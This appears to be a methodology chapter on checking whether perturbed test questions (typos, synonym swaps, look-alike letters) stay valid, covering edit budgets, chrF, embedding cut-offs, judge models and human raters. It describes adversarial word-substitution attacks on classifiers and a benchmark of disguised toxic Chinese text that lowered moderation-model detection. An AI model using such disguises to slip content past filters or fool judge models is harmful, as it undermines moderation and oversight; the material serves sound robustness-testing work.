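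Newer models lose much less accuracy from the same typos. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied MulTypo to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on clean text, 84.9% at a 10% typo rate, 83.9% at 40% and 80.8% at 70%. The loss of about 5 points at the heaviest rate suggests most questions were still answerable, though with four options a model will sometimes guess the answer to an unreadable one.

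MulTypo's human evaluation tested only whether the typos looked natural. At least 15 people per language each judged 30 sentences, half with MulTypo's errors and half with errors from a naive script that ignored keyboard layout. In English, they judged an average of 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive script's 15. The difference was statistically significant in every language except Arabic.

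A natural-looking typo can still mislead. For example, MulTypo's rules allow the letter swap that turns "casual" into "causal". Zhao and colleagues also tried WikiTypo, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. They note that it includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, even though it should be the most realistic source of typos.

They also found that models cope much better with MulTypo's errors than with the naive script's. On MGSM at a 70% rate, Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8% with MulTypo and 12.0% with the naive script. They suggest this is because models have seen realistic typos in training. Hu and colleagues' results make it doubtful that keyboard layout explains much of that gap. When they changed only the source of the replacement letter, using a neighbouring key lowered the score by 3.1 points and using a random letter lowered it by 3.6.

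Another possibility is that the naive script damaged more questions. Zhao and colleagues say that it made the same four kinds of error without the keyboard rules, but they don't say whether it protected numbers. The gap was 27 points in arithmetic and no more than 6 on any other task, as one would expect if the script changed digits. The two experiments used different models and doses, so this remains a guess. Running the naive script again with numbers protected would easily settle the question.

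### How validity falls as the budget grows

Chen and colleagues built a toolkit, RobTest, on the idea that validity falls as the amount of change rises, and they had people test that idea. For each type and size of edit, three annotators saw 50 altered texts that had caused a model to make an error, alongside the originals and their labels. They voted on whether the label still applied and the relevant meaning had survived. The table gives the share they accepted as valid.

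| Amount of change | Typos (share of characters) | Typos, one per word (share of words) | Changed word endings (share of words) | Synonyms (share of words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 10% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| 30% | 26% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% | 82% | 98% | 14% |
| 80% | 2% | 64% | 98% | 14% |

The two columns for typos are weak evidence that a limit of one edit per word keeps texts valid, because most of the difference between them comes from their different units. A word with its following space is about six characters long, so one typo in 30% of the words changes only about 5% of the characters. At 5% of characters, the texts without the per-word limit were 96% valid, which is nearly as good as with the limit. The limit may still help, as Hu and colleagues' comparison suggests.

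Replacing words with synonyms is unsafe at every limit in the table. Even when the script replaced only 5% of the words, more than half of the texts failed the check.

Choosing only texts that had fooled a model probably raised the share of texts judged damaged, while showing annotators the originals probably lowered it. The sampling error is also large with only 50 texts per cell. A result of 48 valid texts out of 50 is compatible with a true valid share of about 87% to 99%.

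RobTest's response to falling validity is to test a model at several doses and give the lighter ones more weight. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ are the scores from the heaviest dose to the lightest, the final score comes from starting with $V_1=\theta_1$ and repeating

$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

up to $V_n$. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the lightest dose counts for half of the final score and the next lightest for a quarter. (Their paper says that a smaller $\beta$ emphasizes heavily altered text, but in this formula a larger one does.) The weighting reduces the influence of damaged texts without removing any. It also applies the same weights to synonyms as to typos, although the synonyms were mostly invalid even at the lightest dose.

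A budget can therefore limit the average damage, but it can't guarantee that any single text is undamaged. This matters most when a tester makes many versions of each text and counts the worst result. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 versions of each film-review sentence, with random typos in 5% of the characters. One of their models labelled 90.1% of the sentences correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 35.5% of them. Much of that difference may be genuine fragility, but if just 1% of versions are damaged, the chance that a set of 100 contains at least one is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

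### Choosing a budget from a pilot test

The obvious way to choose a budget is to raise the dose until accuracy starts to fall and stop there. The trouble is that the curve would bend in the same place whether the model had begun to struggle or the questions had become unreadable. A tester needs a second curve, for the share of damaged items at each dose:

1. Fix the rules that won't vary: the protected words, the types of edit and a limit of one edit per word.
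2. Take a few hundred questions that the model answers correctly in their original form. Make one random version of each at several doses, for example with a typo in 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the words.
3. Score the model on every version and record the drop at each dose.
4. At each dose, ask people to answer a random sample of the altered questions without seeing the originals, and count the items that are damaged.
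5. Choose a dose at which damage could explain only a small part of the drop.

The last step uses the fact that a damaged item can turn at most one correct answer into a failure, so the share of damaged items is the most that damage can contribute to the drop. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Words with a typo | Drop in accuracy | Damaged items | Largest part of the drop due to damage |
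|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 6 points | 1% | 17% |
| 40% | 14 points | 5% | 36% |
| 80% | 33 points | 24% | 73% |

The best choice here is 20%. The smallest change damages the fewest questions, but the drop is so small that even a few damaged questions could account for half of it. A fixed rule such as "at least 95% valid" doesn't account for this, since it would accept a test with 4% damaged questions and a 3-point drop.

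The less text is changed, the more items people need to check for damage. If readers find no damaged items in a sample of 50, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, and it takes about 300 items with no damage to lower that upper bound to 1%. When a tester can't check that many, a moderate amount of change that causes a larger drop in performance will often give a clearer result than a very small amount. A pilot's results also apply only to the kind of text it used. A limit on changes that works for long arithmetic problems may be far too high for one-line reviews.

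## Checking meaning with automatic measures and judge models

An edit budget limits how much of a text changes, but a single edit can still change the correct answer. People can catch such edits, but checking every item takes time, so testers often use software to score each perturbed text against its original and discard any item that scores below a cut-off. The software may count shared strings, compare numerical representations of meaning, predict whether people can read a word, or ask a language model to judge the pair.

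### String overlap

The measures that need the least computation count the pieces of text that two versions share. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts matching words and word sequences, so a misspelt word matches nothing. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. chrF counts matching short runs of characters, so "dosse" still matches much of "doses".

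To calculate chrF, a program lists every run of one to six characters in each text, usually ignoring spaces. Precision $P$ is the share of the altered text's runs that also occur in the original, and recall $R$ is the share of the original's runs that survive. The program averages both over the six lengths and combines them:

$$\text{chrF}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

The usual choice, $\beta=2$, gives recall more weight.

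Without spaces, the clinic question has 55 characters. Changing "3" to "8" alters one of the 55 single characters, two of the 54 pairs, and so on up to six of the 50 runs of six. $P$, $R$ and chrF all come to 0.93. The harmless "dosse" scores 0.92 and "wxqk" scores 0.91. The "8 doses" version, whose answer changed from 12 to 32, scores highest of the three, so any cut-off that keeps "dosse" also keeps it.

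Michel and colleagues compared these measures with human ratings. They altered one, two or three words in each of 900 French sentences and had people rate how close the meaning was to the original, from 0 to 5. chrF correlated best with the ratings, at 0.586, against 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. On the 300 sentences altered by swapping letters, however, its correlation was only 0.383. Readers may have understood nearly all of those sentences and rated them alike, which would limit any measure's correlation, but chrF is still a weak check on typos.

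In the same ratings, 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, meaning essentially equal, had a chrF above 78 out of 100. This suggests that a cut-off of 78 would keep most valid items, but it doesn't show how many damaged ones would also pass. The "8 doses" question, for example, is damaged but would pass with a chrF of 93.

Short texts have the opposite problem, because each edit affects a larger share of the runs. One of the sentences, "C'était en Juillet 1969", became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" and scored only 54, though hardly any French reader would fail to recognize the month. A tester who relies on chrF needs different cut-offs for different text lengths. It also makes sense to add an exact check on key words, since a few lines of code can confirm that every numeral, unit and negation in the original is still there.

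### Weighing damage to the source against damage to the output

Michel and colleagues used these scores to judge attacks on translation models. Their criterion is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let $s_{src}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1. Let $s_{tgt}$ be the similarity between the model's translation and a reference translation, measured before and after the attack. The *target relative decrease* is

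$$d_{tgt}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{tgt}^{\text{before}}-s_{tgt}^{\text{after}}}{s_{tgt}^{\text{before}}}\right)$$

Dividing by the earlier score puts easy and hard languages on the same scale. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as 0.25, and so does a fall from 0.40 to 0.30. The attack's success is

$$S=s_{src}+d_{tgt}$$

An attack counts as successful if $S$ is above 1, or equivalently if $d_{tgt}>1-s_{src}$, which means the translation lost more than the source did.

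They compared three attacks, each altering three words per sentence. The *unconstrained* attack could substitute any word from the model's vocabulary. The *nearest-neighbour* attack could substitute only one of the ten words that the model represented most similarly to the original. The *character-swap* attack swapped neighbouring letters within a word. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and the character-swap attack turned it into "Puorquoi".

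The table gives the averages for French–English translation by a word-based LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time.

| Attack | Source similarity | Target decrease | Success $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 (just below 1) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the translations most, so it would have ranked first in a comparison that ignored the source. Character swaps did almost as much damage and left far more of the source intact. Whether the unconstrained attack's $S$ is above or below 1 means little, since it was 1.005 on a version of the same model that splits words into smaller pieces.

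The framework also inherits chrF's faults. After the letter swaps in "Juillet", the model's translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month disappeared, but the overlap with the reference translation didn't fall, so the target decrease was 0. The attack scored only 0.54, even though the input was readable and the translation was bad.

The criterion rules out much less when questions have a single right answer. Each failure takes the score from 1 to 0, so $d_{tgt}$ is 1 and $S$ is $1+s_{src}$. A failure then counts as a success for the alteration whenever the altered text shares anything with the original, and the "8 doses" question gets 1.93. Michel and colleagues say that a classification test would need a different success threshold. But because every failure has the same $d_{tgt}$, a threshold on $S$ only sets a minimum source similarity, which the tester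 still has to choose.

### Embedding similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence. A model learns to give similar lists to words or sentences with related meanings, so "film" and "movie" come out close although they share few letters. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

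It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Morris and colleagues treat preserved meaning as one of four constraints that an attack may have to satisfy. They illustrate the constraints with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, while "I compares thee" breaks the grammar. Heavy misspelling exceeds a limit on edit distance, and "Am I gonna compare thee" might make a reader suspect tampering. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may need to satisfy all four constraints. Grammar and suspicion matter less in a robustness test, because a clumsy version of the clinic question still has the answer 12.

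People compared original and altered reviews and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The target was an average of at least 4. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by GeneticAttack, which breeds successive generations of altered texts, averaged 2.70.

TextFooler already set a minimum embedding similarity for replacement words, but that minimum was only 0.5. To find a better value, Morris and colleagues asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, plotted the answers against cosine similarity, and chose 0.9. Keeping that value fixed, they generated texts with sentence-similarity cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99, had ten people rate each of 100 texts per cut-off, and chose 0.98.

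Anyone setting a cut-off could copy this procedure, but it is safer to count the individual texts that fall short than to rely on the average. A set that averages 4 can still contain many damaged texts. For example, a set in which half the texts score 5 and half score 3 would pass.

The table gives the attack success rates against BERT. The last three rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time.

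| Checks applied | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | MR (one-sentence film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Word cut-off 0.9, sentence cut-off 0.98, grammar checker | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Same, without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Same, without the sentence cut-off | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Same, without the word cut-off | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

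The word cut-off accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than under TextFooler's original limits, even though the embedding of every altered review still had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to that of its original. The embedding of a long review evidently shifts very little when a few of its words change.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found the same insensitivity in shorter texts. They replaced up to ten words in news items and measured similarity to the originals with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common sentence-embedding model. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more,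 and many attacks use a cut-off of about 0.85 or lower. The ranges for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

### Why strict cut-offs rejected so many attacks

The strict cut-offs rejected harmless edits as well as damaging ones, and the ten randomly chosen attacks that Morris and colleagues print in full include both kinds. The cut-offs blocked two edits in which TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and a story "powerful enough" to a story "pompous enough". A reader might well change the label in both cases. They also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which switched the classifier from negative to positive but would hardly sway a person.

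We can't tell from the average ratings how many texts were valid and how many were damaged. If valid texts averaged 4.5 and damaged ones 2, the original IMDB average of 3.41 would mean that 56% of the texts were valid and that valid attacks succeeded on about 48% of the reviews. If damaged texts averaged 3 instead, valid attacks would have succeeded on about 23%. Both success rates are above the 13.9% that remained under the strict cut-offs, which suggests that many valid attacks were lost, but the assumed ratings are guesses.

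Chiang and Lee's analysis of which words pass a cut-off provides better evidence. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they looked up synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in a different sense, antonyms and inflected forms. For example, "commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the right sense for "I highly recommend it", but "urge" isn't. They measured how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

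The result was 0.980 for antonyms, because the word embeddings that TextFooler uses were trained further to push antonyms apart. It was only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For inflected forms it was 0.433, worse than chance, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the cut-off therefore removes many good synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number.

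Chiang and Lee found that the stricter version of TextFooler often changed only the form of a verb. The grammar checker should have caught these errors but mostly didn't. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of about 1,000 correct news items, the checker flagged an average of 0.97 errors per item.

The strict cut-offs thus changed what the attack tested. Many of its remaining successes involved wrong verb endings, which readers can usually ignore, so they are decent evidence of fragility. But 13.9% probably underestimates how often a good synonym could fool BERT. The surviving texts were not all sound either, since the altered Yelp reviews still averaged only 3.94.

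### Predicting legibility

Sentence embeddings poorly predict whether a person can read a disguised word such as "εrgo" for "ergo". In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict legibility directly. A program replaced letters with look-alikes from more than 100 writing systems. Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and chose the more legible one. They could also answer that the two were equally legible or that neither was legible.

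The resulting dataset, LEGIT, contains 21,660 pairs made from 7,600 words. The best model was adapted from TrOCR, a program that reads text in images. It receives a picture of the altered word next to the original and gives a score. An altered word that scores above 0 counts as legible.

The model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.905 on words that were not in its training data. The score was 0.960 on words where all three annotators agreed, but only 0.726 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, where a tester would need the most help. The model still got 87% of the words right, compared with 68% for a simple rule that used only the share of replaced letters and the closeness of the look-alikes.

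At a cut-off of 0, about 9% of the words that the model classified as legible were illegible. If a question contained three altered words and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegible word would be $1-0.914^3$, or 24%. A higher cut-off would reduce this risk but would also discard more legible words.

An altered word can also be legible but mean something else. If "man" becomes "ban", an annotator who can't see the original will find nothing wrong. Seth and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out words of fewer than four letters, so their dataset lacks "not", "two" and "mg". It also has no numerals. The dataset covers only replaced letters, so the scores may not apply to words with missing or swapped letters. Because the annotators saw single words, the model probably underestimates what people can read in a sentence. The model is best used to filter out unreadable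 look-alikes, alongside a dictionary check for edits that produce another real word.

### Judge models

A language model used as a judge can, in principle, notice that changing "3" to "8" changes the answer. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, used one in a test of models that answer questions from a supplied document. Their attacks reworded the question and left the document alone. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accepted a reworded question $q'$ only if each version entailed the other:

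$$\text{Eq}(q,q')=\text{Entail}(q\Rightarrow q')\wedge\text{Entail}(q'\Rightarrow q)$$

Checking entailment in both directions catches lost detail. "The clinic gives 3 doses a week" entails "The clinic gives doses every week", but the reverse doesn't hold. The judge model was also told to check whether the new question omitted key information, added anything irrelevant, or would have a different correct answer.

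They compared the judge with embedding cut-offs on an attack that replaces words in the question. With a cut-off of 0.90, the attack succeeded on every question for both of the small models they tested, but the judge rejected all or nearly all of those successes. With a very strict cut-off of 0.99, the judge's check reduced the success rate from 80% to 20% of questions for one model and from 83% to 17% for the other, so it rejected at least three-quarters of the successful attacks. (The paper gives lower rejection rates, 60% and 67%, because it calculates them as shares of all questions.) The percentages are consistent with only 12 to 15 questions per setting, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

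The judge wasn't always right. Two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples, and each person's agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64. If half the pairs were equivalent, the judge and a person would have disagreed on roughly one pair in six.

One published attack shows how a change to a key word can go unnoticed. The document reports that investigators first blamed an earthquake on the Yangsan fault and later on the Jangsa fault. The original question asks for the "initial suspected cause", but the reworded one asks for "the leading theory", so a careful reader could answer "Jangsa" instead of "Yangsan". The model replied that it couldn't answer, and the paper presents this as a failure on an equivalent question.

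A judge model can also do the task itself. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, introduced a word-replacement attack that needs few queries to the target model. They gave GPT-4o the texts that had fooled BERT and measured how often its label matched the original one and how often it reported fully understanding the text. Separately, ten volunteers labelled 50 attacked texts from each of two datasets.

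| Dataset | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o correct on attacked texts | GPT-4o "fully understood" | Volunteers correct on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% | 70.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% | not tested |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% | not tested |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o's average was within about four points of the volunteers' on both datasets. That is encouraging, but the volunteers' texts came from a version of the attack with a larger query limit, and similar averages don't prove that both had trouble with the same texts.

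For the one-sentence reviews, it is hard to accept Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the volunteers' results confirm their attack preserves meaning. The volunteers' accuracy was 70.4%, and guessing between the two possible labels would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, the original sentiment was clear to them only about 41% of the time.

The news results show why the question given to the judge should match the task. GPT-4o fully understood only 15.5% of the attacked news items but got the topic right for 87.4%, presumably because a few surviving words are enough to identify a sports story. A tester who discarded every item the judge didn't fully understand would lose most of the valid ones.

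The same experiment suggests that a similarity cut-off chosen on one dataset may not suit another. The attacked MR and AG News texts had almost the same average sentence similarity to their originals (0.848 and 0.850), but GPT-4o recovered the label for 66% of the MR texts and 87% of the AG News texts.

Since a judge usually answers yes or no, the tester has to measure its error rates instead of choosing a number on a scale. Let $a_v$ be the share of valid items that the judge accepts and $a_d$ the share of damaged items that it accepts. If a share $q$ of the items was damaged before the check, the share afterwards is

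$$q'=\frac{q\,a_d}{q\,a_d+(1-q)\,a_v}$$

A judge might accept 90% of valid items and 15% of damaged ones. If 10% of the items were damaged before the check, as might happen with random typos, 1.8% of the accepted items would still be damaged. If 57% were damaged, as in the earlier calculation for adversarial search, the figure would be 18%.

An adversarial search makes this problem worse because it tends to find the damaged edits that the judge wrongly accepts. The same formula and risk apply to a cut-off on chrF or cosine similarity.

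### When the judge shares the model's weaknesses

Using one language model to check a test of another is partly circular. Suppose a typo causes both the tested model and the judge to misinterpret a text that a person could read easily. The judge labels the meaning as changed, the tester discards the item, and the results omit a real weakness.

A judge that has trouble with the same texts as the tested model can distort the score considerably. For example, if the model fails 100 of 1,000 valid items, its true failure rate is 10%. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items that the model answered correctly but half of those that it failed, 855 successes and 50 failures remain, and the measured failure rate is 5.5%. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes at random, the measured rate would have stayed at about 10%.

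Weaknesses shared by the judge and the tested model can also make the tested model look more robust than it is. If neither detects that "not" has become "now", the judge accepts the item and the tested model is marked correct for giving the original answer, which no longer fits the text.

A judge may also call an altered question equivalent to the original when a person would find it unanswerable. A judge that is given both versions can fill in a missing word from the original, which the tested model never had. It may also have memorized the question from its training data. And language models can read some text that almost nobody can, such as Base64, an encoding that turns words into seemingly random characters.

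People read other texts better than models do. Seth and colleagues asked GPT-3 to recover 1,000 disguised words that annotators had marked as legible, and its accuracy fell as more letters were replaced. Current models may well do better, but a judge model that had the same difficulty would discard the items that reveal a gap between models and people.

Two studies of judges in other roles suggest that good results on ordinary text don't guarantee reliable judgments on altered text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges of whether a model's reply is harmful can score well on standard data but fail on the distorted text that attacks produce. It also found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example in which a tiny change to a text raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. Neither study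 tested judgments of equivalence, but perturbed questions are also unusual text, so similar problems may arise.

Sharma and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both as the judge and as one of the models under test. They found that it judged outputs from Gemini and GPT-5-nano about equally well. This is reasonable evidence that it didn't favour its own answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge and the tested model misread the same questions. The judge and the tested model overlapped less in Guo and colleagues' evaluation, because GPT-4o judged texts that had been selected to fool BERT.

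Choosing a judge from a different developer probably helps, though models trained on similar text may still share weaknesses. A judge that answers the perturbed question without seeing the original can't use the original to work out what the question means. If it answers correctly, that is fairly good evidence that the item is valid, unless the judge guessed or relied on memory. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the perturbation damaged the question, because the judge may itself be fragile.

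The tester can look for weaknesses that the judge shares with the tested model by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including rejections. The sample should cover items that the tested model answered correctly and items that it failed. If the judge wrongly rejected many more valid items among the failures than among the correct answers, the filtered score understates the model's fragility.

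## Checking readability and correct answers with human readers

An altered item is valid only if a reader can still work out the original answer, so the most direct check is to give it to readers. Researchers have asked people whether they can read a text, whether it means the same as the original, what its correct answer is, and whether it looks altered. The same text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so the result depends heavily on which one the tester asks.

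### Why the four questions get different answers

If a script changes "clinic" to "pharmacy" in the clinic question, the meaning changes slightly but the answer is still 12. Misspelling "doses" as "dosse" makes the text look altered, but the answer remains 12. The "8 doses" version reads well and looks unaltered, but its answer is 32.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* covers all four questions. Its researchers showed 378 people film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-replacement attacks had altered some of the reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. Each person first saw five altered and five unrelated original reviews, one at a time. They said whether each review was positive or negative, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four other altered reviews next to the originals and rated from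 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived. The table gives the averages for all nine attacks and for five of them.

| Texts | Correct sentiment | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 3.44 | – | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.60 | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 3.06 | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.71 | 2.09 | 63.9% |
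| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.26 | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 2.64 | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 | 55.9% |

CLARE's texts were the second clearest of the nine, but people identified the original sentiment only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. CLARE, BAE and BeamAttack all use a masked language model to fill gaps, which tends to produce fluent sentences with a different meaning. By contrast, people found nearly two-thirds of the Kuleshov attack's texts suspicious but got the sentiment right almost as often as for the originals. A tester who screened attacks for natural-looking text would prefer BAE to Kuleshov and end up with far more damaged items.

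Readers found reviews with more altered words less clear and more suspicious, but the researchers found no correlation between the number of altered words and how often readers identified the sentiment correctly.

Changing a word can alter a sentence's meaning without changing the correct label for the whole review. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), one review calls a film one of the "dullest" the writer has seen. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Human raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. The original label is therefore still correct, and the classifier's error is good evidence of fragility.

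### Which question a test needs

If a test reuses the original answer key, people need to answer the altered items, because the key is usable only if their answers match it. Readability ratings can help explain a mismatch, but they can't replace those answers. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as translation, it is more useful to have people compare the meaning of the altered text with that of the original. Whether a text looks altered matters when it has to pass for ordinary writing, as a phishing email does.

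Human readers can't reliably determine some labels from the text alone. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, used TextFooler against a classifier that predicts a reviewer's gender from a Trustpilot review. Readers would often have to guess the gender even from the original review, so their answers would be little help in judging whether the changes had damaged the text. Tonni and her co-authors instead showed people both versions and asked how close they were.

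Text used to test moderation filters must be understandable to its intended readers, even if it looks strange. People who post abuse often disguise words to get past a filter while keeping them recognizable to other users. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNTP, a benchmark of 20,087 toxic sentences disguised in eight ways, such as splitting a character into its parts, writing a word in Latin letters or replacing it with emojis.

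One of the eight disguises replaces characters with others that sound the same. In one example, a four-character insult becomes four characters that mean nothing together, but a Chinese speaker who reads them aloud will hear the insult. The text is obviously altered, yet sentences disguised this way scored 4.2 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, above the overall average of 3.94. When the models received instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 81% for undisguised sentences to 49% for these, and o3-mini's fell from 92% to 49%. Rejecting text because it looked altered would have removed some of the most informative items in the benchmark.

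Yang and colleagues had four native speakers rate readability and discarded sentences that scored below 3. Eight versions of 2,533 sentences would make 20,264 items, so this seems to have removed under 1% of them. The same four people had checked which words in the original sentences were toxic, so they may have remembered some of the originals.

A readability score also doesn't show whether a sentence is still abusive. Yang and colleagues point out that the initials "SR" could stand for the Chinese for "kill someone" or for "birthday". A reader could find a sentence clear with either meaning. For a filter test, it would be safer to ask the platform's users what the sentence means and whether it is abusive.

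### Showing the text and wording the questions

People should answer an altered question before they see the original, because the original would reveal what any garbled words were. Comparing their meanings requires both versions, so it should come afterwards. Raters also shouldn't see two versions of the same item at different points in the session, because they may remember the first.

A "can't tell" option is important if a task has only two possible answers. Without one, people who can't understand a text will guess, and about half of their guesses will match the answer key. The option also helps on a sentiment scale from 1 to 5, where a score of 3 could otherwise mean either that the review is mixed or that the rater has no idea.

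Inconsistently worded questions can also cause problems. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people who saw a text alone were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that it had no errors. When they saw it beside the original, they were asked whether the alteration had introduced errors, so "yes" meant that it had. The reported results are odd. Of the nine attacks, CLARE had the highest error rate when people saw its texts alone (53.8%) and the lowest when they also saw the originals (16.4%). BERT-ATTACK had the lowest rate when its texts were seen alone (23.7%) and the highest when the originals were shown too (55.4%). Texts with more altered words were also reported to have fewer errors.

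All of this would make sense if the analysis had counted "yes" to the first question as an error, but that is only a guess. A tester can avoid the problem by wording every question so that "yes" means the same thing.

### A baseline on clean items

People sometimes disagree with an answer key even when the text is intact, so readers should also be shown some unaltered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports that people misclassified 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so 28% isn't the share of reviews that were damaged by the changes.

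Let $m_{\text{clean}}$ be the share of original items for which people give the answer in the key, and $m_{\text{altered}}$ the share of altered items. If people would match the key on a share $m_{\text{damaged}}$ of damaged items, the share of damaged items is

$$q=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.888 and $m_{\text{altered}}$ is 0.719. If the damage left people guessing, $m_{\text{damaged}}$ would be 0.5 and $q$ would be about 44%. If every damaged review had clearly reversed its sentiment, people would match the old label only by mistake, about 11% of the time, and $q$ would be about 22%. The baseline narrows $q$ to a range, and a "can't tell" option would narrow it further by separating confusion from reversal.

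### How many raters and how much agreement

One rater per item may be enough to estimate how common damage is across a test, but deciding whether to keep a particular item usually takes several raters. The table compares four rules for a yes/no task. It assumes that each rater matches the answer key on 90% of valid items, guesses when an item is unreadable, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

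| Raters who must match the key | Valid items kept | Unreadable items kept |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 90% | 50% |
| Two of three | 97% | 50% |
| Four of five | 92% | 19% |
| Five of five | 59% | 3% |

Requiring two of three raters to match the key rarely removes valid items, but it is no better than a single rater at removing unreadable ones, because at least two of three raters who are guessing will match the key half the time. Requiring all five raters to match removes almost every unreadable item, but also 41% of the valid ones. Requiring four of five is a reasonable compromise.

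A strict rule can also bias the test. The valid items it discards will tend to be the difficult ones, and if the model fails more often on those, it will look more robust on the remaining items than it is. Researchers can check for this bias if they keep the votes for discarded items.

### Training and paying raters

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) screened raters thoroughly for AdvGLUE, their adversarial version of GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They recruited 100 people per task through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Each person read instructions with examples and answered 20 unaltered items, seeing the correct answer after each. Only those who got at least 85% right could go on to rate altered items, and this work paid twice as much as the training.

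Of the 100 people, 70 qualified on sentiment but only 33 on MNLI, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without the training stage, most of the people judging altered MNLI items would have had trouble with the clean ones.

Another safeguard is the attention check, a question with an obvious answer that catches people who aren't reading. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* included two in each questionnaire. The study recruited 200 participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid them £3 each, which worked out at £9.89 an hour.

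Timing a task in a pilot before setting the pay helps to make the pay fair. Mozes and colleagues paid $12.40 for a job that included altering film reviews by hand, which they expected to take less than an hour. The main part alone took an average of 111 minutes, which put the average pay below $7 an hour, although breaks may have lengthened some sessions. A task that takes twice as long as promised is unfair and gives people a reason to rush.

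### How many items to check

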